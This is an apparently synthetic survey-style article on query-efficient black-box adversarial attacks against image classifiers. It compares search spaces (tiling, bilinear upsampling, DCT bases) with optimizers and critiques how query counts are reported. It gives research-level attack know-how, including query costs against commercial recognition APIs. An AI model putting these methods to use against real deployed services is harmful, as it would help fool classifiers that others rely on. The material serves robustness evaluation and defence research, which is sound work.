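# Search Space or Optimizer: What Makes Black-Box Attacks on Image Classifiers Query-Efficient

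## How black-box attacks on image classifiers work and how they are scored

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class, such as "tabby cat" or "fire truck". The class with the highest score is its prediction. An adversarial example is a picture altered slightly so that the prediction is wrong, although a person would still name the right class. An attacker who has the network's weights can find such a picture fairly easily, because the gradient shows which way to change each pixel. A black-box attacker works without the weights, submitting images and using the answers to decide what to try next. Each submitted image and its answer make one query, and researchers rank these attacks largely by how few queries they need.

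That number fell steeply between 2017 and 2020. Better optimizers, the rules that use past answers to choose the next image to submit, may be part of the reason. But researchers also shrank the search space, the set of variables that the optimizer adjusts, for instance by giving every pixel in a square block the same change. Many papers did both at once, so the published reductions alone don't show which was responsible.

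### Adversarial examples and the bound on the change

Let x be an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and let f_k(x) be the score the classifier gives to class k. The scores may be the network's raw outputs, called logits, or probabilities that add up to one. An adversarial example has to be similar to x. According to *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026), the first papers required changes to be invisible to the human eye, but nobody can run that test thousands of times, so researchers instead cap a mathematical distance between the two images. This cap is the perturbation bound, ε.

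The change to an image is usually measured by one of two distances. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. With a limit of ε = 0.05, a common choice, every value may move, but by no more than about 13 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) limits it to 5 in tests on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in this field. An attacker could reach that limit by shifting all the values of a 224 × 224 colour image by about 0.013 each, or by moving just 25 values all the way from 0 to 1. A change of 0.05 to every value of the same image has an l2 length of about 19, nearly four times the limit. Query counts measured under one bound are therefore a poor guide to query counts under the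 other.

The attacker's aim matters as much as the bound. An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier gives any wrong class, which leaves 999 possibilities on a thousand-class problem, while a targeted attack has to produce one wrong class chosen in advance. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) reports an average of 630 queries for untargeted attacks on Inception v3, a widely used ImageNet network, and 6,662 for targeted ones, which were also allowed ten times the query budget. When the budgets are equal, targeted attacks fail more often. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that paints thin strokes over about 1% of the picture instead of changing all of it faintly. Within 10,000 queries, the untargeted version fooled the network ResNet-50 on 92.8% of images and the targeted version on 31.8%.

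### The attack as a minimization problem

To search, the attacker needs a number that shows how close an image is to being misclassified. The usual choice is the margin loss: the score of the true class y minus the best score among all the other classes. The untargeted attack is then a constrained minimization over altered images x′:

minimize L(x′) = f_y(x′) − max_{k≠y} f_k(x′)

subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, with every value of x′ between 0 and 1.

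The classifier predicts the true class as long as the margin is positive, so the attack succeeds once the margin drops below zero. The attack does not need to find the minimum margin, since any image within the bound with a negative margin is enough.

Suppose a classifier sorts images into three classes and is given a picture of a cat. The made-up scores below illustrate an attack that tries one altered image at a time.

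| Image submitted | Cat | Fox | Dog | Margin | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.37 | starts here |
| Trial 1 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.46 | discards the change |
| Trial 2 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 | keeps the change |
| Trial 3 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.43 | −0.02 | stops: success |

The attack took four queries. Fox was the runner-up for most of them, but the classifier's final label was dog, which is fine for an untargeted attacker because any wrong label counts as success. An attacker who wanted "fox" would have to continue, and would track the fox score, which fell in trial 3, instead of this margin.

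In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) give this loop, in which the attacker keeps a change only if it lowers the loss, as the general scheme for score-based attacks. They note that proposing one candidate may take several queries, so the number of iterations can be well below the number of queries. This happens in attacks that estimate a gradient, where the attacker uses a batch of queries to find a direction before taking a step. Papers also differ in the loss they use. Some maximize the cross-entropy, a standard training loss that rises as the probability of the true class falls, but the constraint and the purpose stay the same.

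### Scores or only a label

The table shows a score-based attack, in which the attacker can read all the scores. In a label-only attack, also called decision-based or hard-label, the classifier returns only its predicted class. For the same four images, it would return "cat", "cat", "cat" and "dog", so the attacker could not tell that trial 1 was a mistake or that trial 2 was progress.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how this loss of information affects the number of queries. They ran targeted attacks on Inception v3 with an l-infinity bound of 0.05 and varied what the attacker could see. The median attack took 11,550 queries with the probabilities of all classes, 49,624 with only the top class and its probability, and 2.7 million with the top label alone, at a somewhat lower success rate (90% against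 99.2%). They had to adapt the attack to each kind of access, so the ratios partly reflect their methods, and later methods need fewer queries with either full probabilities or labels alone. A large gap remains, however. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a defence paper, reports that the strongest score-based attacks take dozens of queries and label-only attacks take thousands.

The number of queries matters partly because commercial services charge for them. Ilyas and colleagues note in the same paper that in 2018 the image-recognition company Clarifai charged about $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, so a million-query attack would have cost around $2,400. An attack limited to 10,000 queries would have cost under $25. Services also limit the rate of requests and take time to answer each one. Some defences inspect a user's past queries for signs of an attack, and Fu and colleagues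 observe that this pushes attackers to use fewer queries, even if doing so takes more computing time.

### A large search, a small budget, and the metrics

Many ImageNet classifiers take colour images of 224 × 224 pixels. With three colour channels, each image has 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 values, and the attacker may change any of them. The query budget is usually 10,000 queries per image, which Andriushchenko and colleagues call standard. Each image therefore has about fifteen values for every query allowed.

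The simplest way to estimate a gradient is to change one value slightly, measure how the score changes, restore the value and repeat with the next. For a 224 × 224 image this takes 150,529 queries, including one for the unchanged image. A single gradient therefore uses fifteen times the entire query budget, and an attack normally takes many gradient steps. Inception v3 accepts larger images, with 268,203 values. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) changes each value both up and down for a better estimate, which brings one full gradient to 536,406 evaluations. It gives the time for one evaluation as tens of milliseconds on a graphics processor. Even at ten milliseconds each, the evaluations for one gradient would take an hour and a half.

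General-purpose solvers are difficult to apply to images because images have so many variables. BOBYQA, a respected program for minimizing functions without derivatives, typically handles up to a few hundred variables (Royer, 2026, *Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks*), but even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

Black-box attacks are feasible because a very rough gradient is often enough to fool a classifier. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, took the true gradient of an ImageNet classifier, kept the correct sign for a random 20% of the values and set the remaining signs by coin toss. One step of size 0.05 in that mostly random direction still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images.

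Three figures usually sum up an attack's performance:

- The failure rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack finds no adversarial example within the budget. The success rate is its complement. Researchers normally attack only images that the classifier gets right to begin with, since a picture it already mislabels would count as a free success.
- Mean queries is the average number of queries per image.
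- Median queries is the number within which half of the images fall.

The mean and median number of queries can differ widely, because most images take few queries and a few take thousands. Against VGG-16-BN, the Square Attack had a failure rate of 0.0%, a mean of 31 queries and a median of 1. The striped pattern it starts with was therefore enough for at least half of the images, and a minority that needed many more queries raised the mean.

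Papers also differ in how they count queries for failed attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues compute query statistics over successful attacks only, which can make an attack that fails on hard images look more efficient. Gupta and colleagues count every failure at the full budget, which gives a higher mean for the same performance. A failure rate also means little without the query budget, which is usually 10,000 for untargeted attacks. Meunier and colleagues allowed 100,000 for targeted attacks, and some recent papers stop at 1,000.

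### From ZOO to present uses

The main families of attack appeared between 2017 and 2020. In 2017 Chen and colleagues introduced ZOO, which estimated the gradient one coordinate at a time and updated pixels in small batches. The 2018 attack of Ilyas and colleagues used natural evolution strategies (NES), which shifted all the pixels at once in random directions and averaged those directions according to the scores. They reported needing two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation. Later that year the bandit attack in *Prior Convictions* reused its gradient estimate from one step to the next and shared changes among neighbouring pixels. On Inception v3, under the l-infinity bound, its failure rate was 4.6%, compared with 22.2% for NES, and it used a mean of 1,117 queries, compared with 1,735. In 2019 Meunier and colleagues introduced a wider range of evolution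 strategies, which sample trial changes from a distribution and adjust it towards the better ones. By 2020 there were also Bayesian attacks, which fit a statistical model to the answers received so far, and random-search attacks, of which the Square Attack is the best known. Attacks used smaller search spaces throughout this period. ZOO already had a form of dimension reduction, and both the bandit attack and the evolutionary one used tiles.

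Black-box attacks are useful for measuring a classifier's robustness even when testers have its weights. In some networks, the gradients hinder gradient-based attacks without making the network more robust, a condition called gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues found this in a network that classifies handwritten digits. With perturbations limited to an l2 norm of 2.5, 100 restarts of a standard gradient attack reduced the network's accuracy to 36.0%, while a single run of the Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 2.4%.

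Researchers test new defences with the same attacks. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence against the bandit attack, the Square Attack and two others, with a limit of 1,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, the defence lowered the Square Attack's success rate under the l-infinity bound from 99.38% to 30.71%. How much such a result shows about a defence depends on the attack used, since an inefficient attack that runs out of queries makes any defence look strong.

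Optimization researchers use the attack problem as a test bed. Suwandi and Yin (2026) use it in *GRAPE* to test a Bayesian method for problems with many variables, and report an average speed-up of 5.4 times over rival methods. Roith and colleagues use it to compare NES with consensus-based optimization, in which a swarm of trial points moves towards its weighted average. Consensus-based optimization did better than comparable methods on untargeted ImageNet attacks but worst on targeted ones, so a ranking of optimizers on the easier, untargeted task may not hold on the harder one.

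Other work from 2026 changes what the optimizer searches over. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) moved six score-based attacks, including NES, the bandit attack and the Square Attack, from pixels into the compressed internal representation of an image generator. The aim is a natural-looking picture rather than a small l-infinity or l2 change. With 720 queries per image, they lowered the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the best attack that prepares its images on a substitute network. Gupta and colleagues search an even smaller space. They describe each stroke by its position, angle, length, width and colour, and choose those few numbers with a simple greedy search.

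## The claim about search spaces and what a fair test requires

The argument that smaller search spaces account for most of the saved queries has three premises:

1. A smaller search space saves queries whichever optimizer the attacker uses.
2. Within one search space, optimizers differ little.
3. Published gains often paired a new optimizer with a better search space than its rivals had.

If all three are true, giving the older optimizers the same tiles or low-frequency patterns would also have greatly reduced the number of queries they needed.

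The 2018 bandit attack changed both the optimizer, by reusing its gradient estimate, and the search space, by sharing changes among neighbouring pixels, so we can't tell from its lead over NES which change helped. Other comparisons are easier to interpret. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that the evolutionary attack of Meunier and colleagues took its tiling from the bandit attack, so tiling itself can't explain why the evolutionary attack beat the bandit attack, although the choice of tile size might.

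A pairing shows only that a comparison is unreliable. Concluding that the search space accounts for most of an attack's efficiency also requires evidence that smaller spaces save queries and that optimizers hardly matter. Many researchers take the saving for granted. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023), a review of 164 black-box attacks, calls finding an effective low-dimensional subspace "the key" to attacks that read all the scores without estimating a gradient, but this summarizes how such attacks work and doesn't measure the saving. Even a measured saving wouldn't show that the space matters more than the optimizer. If tiles halved the number of queries and a better optimizer halved it again, the two would deserve equal credit. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that changing the optimizer has little effect compared with changing the space.

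People who credit the optimizer can reply that query counts kept falling after tiles became public in 2018. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared attacks on Inception v3 under the l-infinity bound. The bandit attack averaged 957 queries in their corrected run, one of the tiled evolutionary attacks averaged 630, and the Square Attack, which has no fixed grid, averaged 197. But the Square Attack changes a whole square of pixels at a time, so a defender of search spaces could say that it wins mainly because of a good choice of shape, not clever use of past answers.

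### When the two factors interact

The number of queries saved by using a smaller search space may depend on the optimizer, which statisticians call an interaction. Both views may therefore be wrong to assume that credit for query efficiency can be divided between the search space and the optimizer. The invented query counts below show an example.

| | Older optimizer | Newer optimizer |
|---|---|---|
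| Every pixel separately | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Tiles | 1,000 | 200 |

A paper that introduced the newer optimizer together with tiles would probably report only the query counts of 2,000 and 200, a tenfold saving. Adding the tiles first cuts the count from 2,000 to 1,000, a factor of 2, and the newer optimizer then cuts it by a factor of 5. Changing the optimizer first cuts the count to 1,600, a factor of 1.25, and the tiles then cut it by a factor of 8. Of the 1,800 queries saved, the tiles therefore account for 1,000 if they are added to the older optimizer and 1,400 if they are added to the newer one. One could average the two and credit the tiles with 1,200, but an attacker would not save that number with either optimizer.

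If Q stands for the number of queries in each cell, the size of the interaction is

R = [Q(pixels, older) / Q(tiles, older)] ÷ [Q(pixels, newer) / Q(tiles, newer)]

which is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 here. Without any interaction R would be 1. That would happen if the newer optimizer needed 800 queries on tiles, because tiles would then halve the count under either optimizer. The number of queries saved would still differ, 1,000 against 800, so it matters whether one compares ratios or differences. Ratios suit these attacks better, since the counts range from dozens to thousands and papers usually report how many times fewer queries an attack needs.

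An interaction can also make optimizers differ more on pixels than on tiles. Suppose the newer optimizer needed 500 queries on pixels and the older one needed 2,000, while both needed about 400 on tiles. The premise that optimizers differ little would then be true on tiles but false on pixels, so a test in one search space can't establish it for all of them.

Interactions do occur in attacks that use the network's gradients. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) split well-known attacks of this kind into interchangeable pieces, such as the loss, the optimizer and an optional random start, then recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new, and tested these on seven datasets. How much a piece helped depended on the data, the network and the other pieces. With one of the optimizers, for instance, leaving out the random start was better in about 51%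 of paired comparisons on ordinary networks, but in 92% on networks trained to resist adversarial examples. In one test on handwritten digits, the ten best attacks on an ordinary network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on a resistant one. These attackers could read the gradient and had no need to save queries, so the results make an interaction plausible for black-box attacks but don't indicate how large it would be.

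### The parts of an attack

"Search space" and "optimizer" are too coarse as labels, because an attack has other parts that can also save queries. Most attacks build each trial image in the same way:

x′ = Π(x + T(z))

Here x is the original image and z is a point in the search space, a list of m numbers. The map T, called the parameterization, turns z into a full-size perturbation, and the map Π brings the result back within the perturbation bound and the valid pixel range. If the attacker searches over every pixel of a 224 × 224 colour image, m is 150,528 and T changes nothing. With tiles, z holds one number for each tile and colour channel, and T copies each number to every pixel of its tile in that channel.

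| Part | What it determines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameterization | which perturbations the attack can reach, and with how many variables | one value per tile |
| Optimizer | how past answers affect the next query | NES averages random directions according to their scores |
| Proposal distribution | which trial changes are likely | Gaussian noise on every variable, or a square in a random place |
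| Starting point | the first perturbation the attacker submits | none, or random stripes |
| Constraint handling | what happens to a trial image that breaks the bound | clipping each value to the nearest allowed one |
| Loss | which number counts as progress | margin or cross-entropy |

A change to any of these can alter the query count. For example, the Square Attack's striped start more than halves its median number of queries compared with a random start. If a tiled attack with a good starting point beats an untiled attack with a poor one, it would be a mistake to attribute the whole difference to the tiles.

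*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) puts 29 query-based attacks into one codebase and splits each into four blocks: initialization, query, perturbation generation and an acceptance check. Researchers can then easily swap one method for another without changing the rest of the code. But the parameterization, the optimizer and the proposal distribution are all in the perturbation block, so a swap can change all three at once.

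### Hard cases

Some designs don't clearly belong to either the search space or the optimizer. A restriction is part of the search space if it limits what the whole search can ever reach, and part of the proposal distribution if it limits only what a single step can try. Fixed tiles restrict the search space, because no number of queries will give two pixels in the same tile different changes. The Square Attack also changes blocks of pixels, but it restricts only the proposal distribution, because its squares can lie anywhere and overlap, and the perturbation they build up doesn't have to follow a grid. Yet the squares serve much the same purpose as tiles, since they make neighbouring pixels change together. Each side of the dispute could count the Square Attack as evidence, which is a good reason to treat proposals as a separate factor.

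In other attacks, the space changes during the search. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe two of these, SignHunter and the attack in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019). Both divide the image into a coarse grid, search over its squares, then refine the grid and search again. Each grid has a definite number of variables, but the rule for splitting the squares is part of the search procedure. Both attacks also try only the two extreme changes, −ε and +ε, for each variable. This makes the space much smaller without reducing the number of variables, so the number of variables is an incomplete measure of the space's size.

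A change of variables raises the opposite problem, because it alters the search without making the space smaller. Some gradient-based attacks write each pixel value as x = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w. Any w gives a valid pixel value, so the attacker doesn't need to clip. But a small step in w moves the pixel by 2x(1 − x) times that step, a factor of 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and 0.095 for a nearly black one with x = 0.05. The optimizer behaves differently on nearly black and mid-grey pixels, although the number of variables and the reachable images are practically the same. This is a parameterization by the definition above, but Sheatsley and colleagues group it with the optimizer. Not using it was better in all 86 of their statistically significant comparisons.

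A small search space can also include knowledge gained elsewhere. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested an attack called BASES, which searches over the weights of several surrogate networks, substitutes that the attacker can inspect in full. With ten surrogates, the search has very few variables. If BASES needs few queries, that is partly because of what the ten networks had already learned about images. A search over ten tiles would have equally few variables but would not use that knowledge.

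### What has to match

A matched comparison changes one part of the attack and keeps the same images, model, perturbation bound, query budget and success criterion. *Guessing Smart* (2018), for example, ran every attack in its main label-only comparison on the same 1,000 images, with the same target classes and, where the method allowed it, the same starting points.

Small differences in set-up can affect results as much as a new method does. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the published code for the bandit attack selected its test images without standardization, the rescaling of pixel values used when training the networks, so the attack ran on the wrong set of images. Fixing this lowered its failure rate on VGG-16-BN under the l-infinity bound from the 8.4% in the original paper to 2.0%. On Inception v3 under the l2 bound, the failure rate fell from 15.5% to 9.8% and the mean number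 of queries from 1,858 to 1,486. If a new attack beat the older figures, part of its lead might have come from the bug.

A fair test also requires equal tuning. Most attacks have settings such as a step size or a tile size, and authors tend to spend more effort tuning their own method than its rivals. The usual remedy is to run each rival at the settings its authors recommend, as *Guessing Smart* and Andriushchenko and colleagues did on ImageNet. This is reasonable, but those settings suit the networks and bounds used in the original experiments. *Guessing Smart* could not confirm one rival's reported advantage over an earlier attack, either because the rival is weaker than reported or perhaps because its recommended settings did not suit the new test. When Andriushchenko and colleagues moved to l2 attacks on a digit classifier, they searched for new settings for both the bandit attack and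 SimBA, another rival.

Equal tuning is especially important when the search space changes, because a step size that is good in one space may be bad in another. Adding 0.01 to one pixel value gives a perturbation with an l2 length of 0.01. In an attack that uses tiles 16 pixels wide, adding 0.01 to one variable changes 256 values, so the length is √256 = 16 times as large. An optimizer tuned on pixels and moved to tiles without adjustment would take steps 16 times too long by this measure, and might seem unable to use the smaller space. The size of the space also needs tuning. The recommended frequency setting for SimBA-DCT, a version of SimBA that works with low-frequency wave patterns, is 28 for ResNet-50 and 38 for Inception v3. Comparing a carefully chosen space with a default one would favour the premise that spaces matter most.

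A fair two-by-two test would give each of the four cells the same number of tuning runs, all on images outside the test set. It would also report how many queries the tuning used, since an attacker would have to make those queries too. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that even a rough search over settings takes too many queries to be practical against an unknown model.

### How averages can favour the attack that fails more

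Averaging query counts over successful attacks only can make an attack that fails on hard images look more efficient than it is. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* warns that this average penalizes the better attack for succeeding on difficult images just before its query budget runs out.

The l2 results of Andriushchenko and colleagues on Inception v3 show how large the effect can be. SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries and the Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of images, compared with 7.1% for the Square Attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore recalculated the averages for the images on which SimBA-DCT, the Square Attack and the bandit attack all succeeded.

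| Attack | Failure rate | Mean over its own successes | Mean over images that all three attacks solve | Mean with 10,000 queries per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 35.5% | 651 | 647 | 3,970 |
| Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 352 | 1,732 |

The order reverses on the shared images. SimBA-DCT's average hardly changes, which suggests that the shared images include nearly all of its successes. If so, the Square Attack must have averaged about 2,800 queries on its remaining successes, which raised its overall mean to 1,100.

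The shared set is fair to both attacks but leaves out the hard images, where a difference in efficiency may matter most. It also depends on which attacks are in the comparison, since adding a weak one removes more images. The last column keeps every image by charging each failure the full budget:

SimBA-DCT: 0.645 × 651 + 0.355 × 10,000 ≈ 3,970

Square Attack: 0.929 × 1,100 + 0.071 × 10,000 ≈ 1,732

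The same calculation gives about 2,320 queries for the bandit attack, so SimBA-DCT goes from the lowest mean of the three to the highest. Counting a failed attack as 10,000 queries is a convention, since nobody knows whether it would have succeeded on the next query or never. The Square Attack comes out ahead for any value above about 2,120, so the exact figure affects the size of its lead but not the order.

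SimBA is designed to keep the l2 length of its changes small, but it has no fixed limit. Andriushchenko and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the final change had a length below 5, so some of SimBA's failures may be images on which it did fool the classifier, but with too large a change. A version that enforced the limit during the search might fail less often. The 35.5% failure rate could therefore reflect how SimBA handles the limit, as well as its search space or optimizer.

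Other papers have also counted each failure as the full query budget. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports means and medians over successes in its main text, then recalculates them in a supplement with each failure counted as 10,000 queries. It points out that the median becomes 10,000 once an attack fails on more than half of the images. If the attack succeeds on more than half, the median over all images is the same whether a failure counts as 10,000 queries or a million, which makes it less arbitrary than the mean.

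This bias matters a great deal for the argument about search spaces, because a small space can save queries on easy images and make some hard ones impossible. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which introduced SimBA, the low-frequency version had a median of 582 queries and the pixel version 944. But the low-frequency version still failed on some images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version could succeed on all of them. An average over successes would reflect the queries the small space saved but not the images it failed on. The same paper tries to avoid this by aiming for a success rate close to 100% before it compares query counts. Another solution is to plot the success rate against the number of queries, which shows both how quickly an attack works and how many images it eventually solves, without having to assign a query count to failures.

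### What reviews of evaluation practice found

Reviewers have found many comparisons that don't meet these conditions. In *Back in Black* (2021), Kaleel Mahmood, Rigel Mahmood and colleagues surveyed 20 attacks and noted that new papers often leave out other leading methods. They proposed a framework for deciding when results from different papers are comparable. Some papers give too little information to decide. The paper on qFool, a label-only attack, for example, reports how small its changes to the image are for a given number of queries but gives no overall success rate.

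Suya and colleagues found that papers often compare attackers who know different things. For example, ODS-RGF, which takes its trial directions from surrogate networks, had beaten the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates. They first made adversarial examples on the surrogates, then ran the Square Attack only on the images for which these didn't work. This cut the Square Attack's average from 2,317 queries to 117, with a 100% success rate. ODS-RGF averaged 1,242 queries and succeeded 97.7% of the time. Its published lead had come from the extra information. Comparing a new optimizer that uses tiles with a rival that uses separate pixels could produce the same kind of error, so a fair test would give both optimizers the tiles.

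Suya and colleagues also showed that an attack that uses less information can be a strong baseline. In targeted attacks where the attacker sees only the top class and its score, their adaptation of the Square Attack clearly beat the existing NES attack. But SignFlip, which uses only the label, did better than both for most query limits. They also recommend reporting local computing time alongside queries, which could change how optimizers rank because some do much more calculation between queries than others.

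Zheng and colleagues removed many differences in set-up by running the attacks in one framework. They also tested whether the choice of images mattered, using five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images with one image per class, and concluded that a set of this kind is varied enough to give reliable results. Among attacks without surrogates, the Square Attack did best in the random-search group and SignHunter in the gradient-estimation group. These rankings compare whole attacks, each with its own search space, so they are more useful for choosing an attack than for explaining why it works. Their history of the field is more relevant here, because they found that most score-based attacks before 2022 improved either query efficiency or success rate, but not both. Some of the reported reductions in queries may therefore have come with more failures.

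Another criticism is that the tests are too easy. Suya and colleagues observe that untargeted attacks on undefended networks often succeed nearly every time, which leaves little room to tell methods apart. This affects the premise that optimizers differ little, since they could look alike simply because the images are easy. Djilani and colleagues argue that researchers still develop black-box attacks mainly against undefended networks and with large perturbation bounds. Their standard limit was 4/255 in the l-infinity norm, less than a third of the common 0.05. In their tests, the Square Attack's success rate fell from 79.04% on an ordinary ResNet-50 to 16.06% on one trained on adversarial examples, and it was still the strongest attack they tried.

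## How tiling, upsampling and low-frequency bases shrink the search

Tiles, enlarged grids and low-frequency waves are different choices of T, the map in x′ = Π(x + T(z)) that turns a short list of numbers z into a full-size perturbation. The attacker fixes m image-sized patterns w₁, …, w_m in advance, and z gives the strength of each one:

T(z) = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_m w_m

If each pattern changes a single value of a single pixel, this is the full search. With fewer, broader patterns, the optimizer has fewer numbers to choose but can only reach sums of those patterns. Broad patterns suit the task because neighbouring pixels often need similar changes. Building the three maps below requires no information about the classifier, and so no queries. The maps treat the colour channels separately, so each formula covers one channel of an image N pixels wide.

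### Tiling

Tiling divides the channel into an n × n grid of blocks and gives each block one variable. With rows and columns numbered from zero, the change to pixel (i, j) is

T(z)_{i,j} = z_{⌊in/N⌋, ⌊jn/N⌋}

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Image software calls this nearest-neighbour upsampling. If n divides N, every tile is k = N/n pixels wide. Otherwise the widths differ by a pixel, so a 50 × 50 grid on a 224-pixel image has tiles 4 or 5 pixels wide.

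Suppose an attack can change each pixel of a 4 × 4 one-channel image by at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. It uses a 2 × 2 grid of changes, with 8 and −8 in the top row and 8 and 8 in the bottom row. Tiling copies each number into a 2 × 2 block of pixels, so four variables determine the changes to all sixteen pixels.

Papers describe their tile grids differently. For the bandit attack, Ilyas and colleagues give the tile size, 6 × 6 pixels, which makes about 50 tiles along each side of Inception v3's 299-pixel images. Meunier and colleagues give the number of tiles along one side, 30 or 50, so their "50 tiles" means a grid of 2,500 tiles.

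Meunier and colleagues also tested a version in which each tile can only be −ε or +ε. The optimizer adjusts two numbers per tile that set the odds of each sign. A 50 × 50 grid in three channels therefore has 15,000 variables instead of 7,500, even though far fewer perturbations are possible. They found comparable results with one number per tile, which is enough to set the odds.

### Bilinear upsampling

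Bilinear upsampling starts from the same small grid but blends neighbouring values instead of copying them. Along one dimension, pixel i lies at grid position u = (i + ½)n/N − ½. If u falls between grid points a and a + 1, and t = u − a, the pixel's change is

(1 − t)z_a + t z_{a+1}

Pixels beyond the outermost grid points take the edge value. Applying the rule along the rows and then down the columns extends it to two dimensions, so each pixel is a weighted average of up to four grid values.

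In the example, the four pixels of a row lie at grid positions −¼, ¼, ¾ and 1¼. A grid row containing p and q therefore becomes p, ¾p + ¼q, ¼p + ¾q, q.

| Pixel row | Tiling | Bilinear upsampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 8, −8, −8 | 8, 4, −4, −8 |
| 2 | 8, 8, −8, −8 | 8, 5, −1, −4 |
| 3 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8, 7, 5, 4 |
| 4 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8 |

Some software places the outermost grid points on the corner pixels, which turns the quarters into thirds but doesn't change the number of variables.

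*QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a label-only attack, treats bilinear upsampling as a set of patterns in the sense above. Each pattern is made by setting one grid value to 1 and the rest to 0, then enlarging the grid. Unlike tiles, neighbouring patterns overlap, which makes l2 length harder to calculate.

### Low-frequency waves

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression uses, writes a channel as a sum of N × N cosine waves of different frequencies. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, restricted attacks to the lowest n frequencies in each direction. The variables are the strengths of these waves, and the inverse transform turns them into pixels:

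T(z)_{i,j} = Σ_{a=0}^{n−1} Σ_{b=0}^{n−1} c_a c_b z_{a,b} cos[π(i + ½)a/N] cos[π(j + ½)b/N]

Here c₀ = √(1/N), and every other c is √(2/N). In the full transform, both sums run to N − 1. In code, the attacker puts the n² variables in the top-left corner of an N × N table of zeros and applies the standard inverse transform.

On the 4 × 4 image, the wave with a = 0 and b = 1 is constant down each column and completes half a cycle across each row. With a strength of 16, it changes the four pixels in each row by about 5.2, 2.2, −2.2 and −5.2. This one variable affects all sixteen pixels, while a tile variable affects only four. The closest tiled pattern raises the left half and lowers the right half by the same constant. It captures about 85% of the wave's squared length but misses the slope within each half. A tiled space and a DCT space with the same number of variables therefore overlap but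 contain different perturbations.

The number of frequencies can also grow during an attack. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, SimBA-DCT starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction and adds another 1/32 whenever it has tried them all without success. For a 224-pixel image, it starts with 28 and adds seven at a time.

### How many variables remain

The counts below are for a 224 × 224 image with three colour channels.

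| Search space | Variables | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel value | 150,528 | none |
| 50 × 50 grid | 7,500 | 20 times |
| 30 × 30 grid | 2,700 | 56 times |
| 28 × 28 DCT frequencies | 2,352 | 64 times |
| 14 × 14 DCT frequencies | 588 | 256 times |
| 7 × 7 DCT frequencies | 147 | 1,024 times |

A grid has the same number of variables whether the attacker enlarges it by tiling or by bilinear upsampling. The usual budget of 10,000 queries allows 1.3 queries per variable on the 50 × 50 grid and about four per variable with 28 × 28 frequencies, compared with one query per fifteen variables when searching the full-resolution image.

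The last three rows are the sizes that Guo and colleagues tested. They set the number of frequencies to an eighth, a sixteenth or a thirty-second of the image's width, so larger images have more variables. A fixed grid has the same number of variables at any image size. On Inception v3, a 50 × 50 grid still has 7,500 variables, which is a 36-fold reduction for that network. SimBA-DCT's recommended setting for the same network is 38 frequencies, or 4,332 variables, which is also about an eighth of the width.

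### How the perturbation bound carries over

The bound limits the full-size perturbation, but the optimizer searches the smaller space, so the attacker needs to know how lengths in the two spaces relate.

With tiling, the same l-infinity bound applies to the grid and the image, because the largest change to any pixel equals the largest grid value. The l2 length is multiplied by the tile width, k, so step sizes need rescaling. In the example, the four grid values have a length of √(4 × 8²) = 16, and the tiled perturbation has a length of 32. On a 224-pixel image with a 28 × 28 grid, the tiles are 8 pixels wide, so an l2 limit of 5 on the image becomes a limit of 0.625 on the grid. Dividing every pattern by k would remove the factor without changing which perturbations are possible.

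Bilinear upsampling also respects the l-infinity bound, since a weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it, but fewer pixels reach the limit. In the example, where every grid value is at the limit of 8, only eight of the sixteen pixels reach it, compared with all sixteen under tiling. This could weaken an attack, because strong l-infinity perturbations tend to push most pixels to the limit. The l2 length depends on how the grid values are arranged as well as on their size. It is 26 in the example, but would be 32 if all four values were 8 and 20 if the signs formed a checkerboard, so an attacker has to measure it on the enlarged perturbation.

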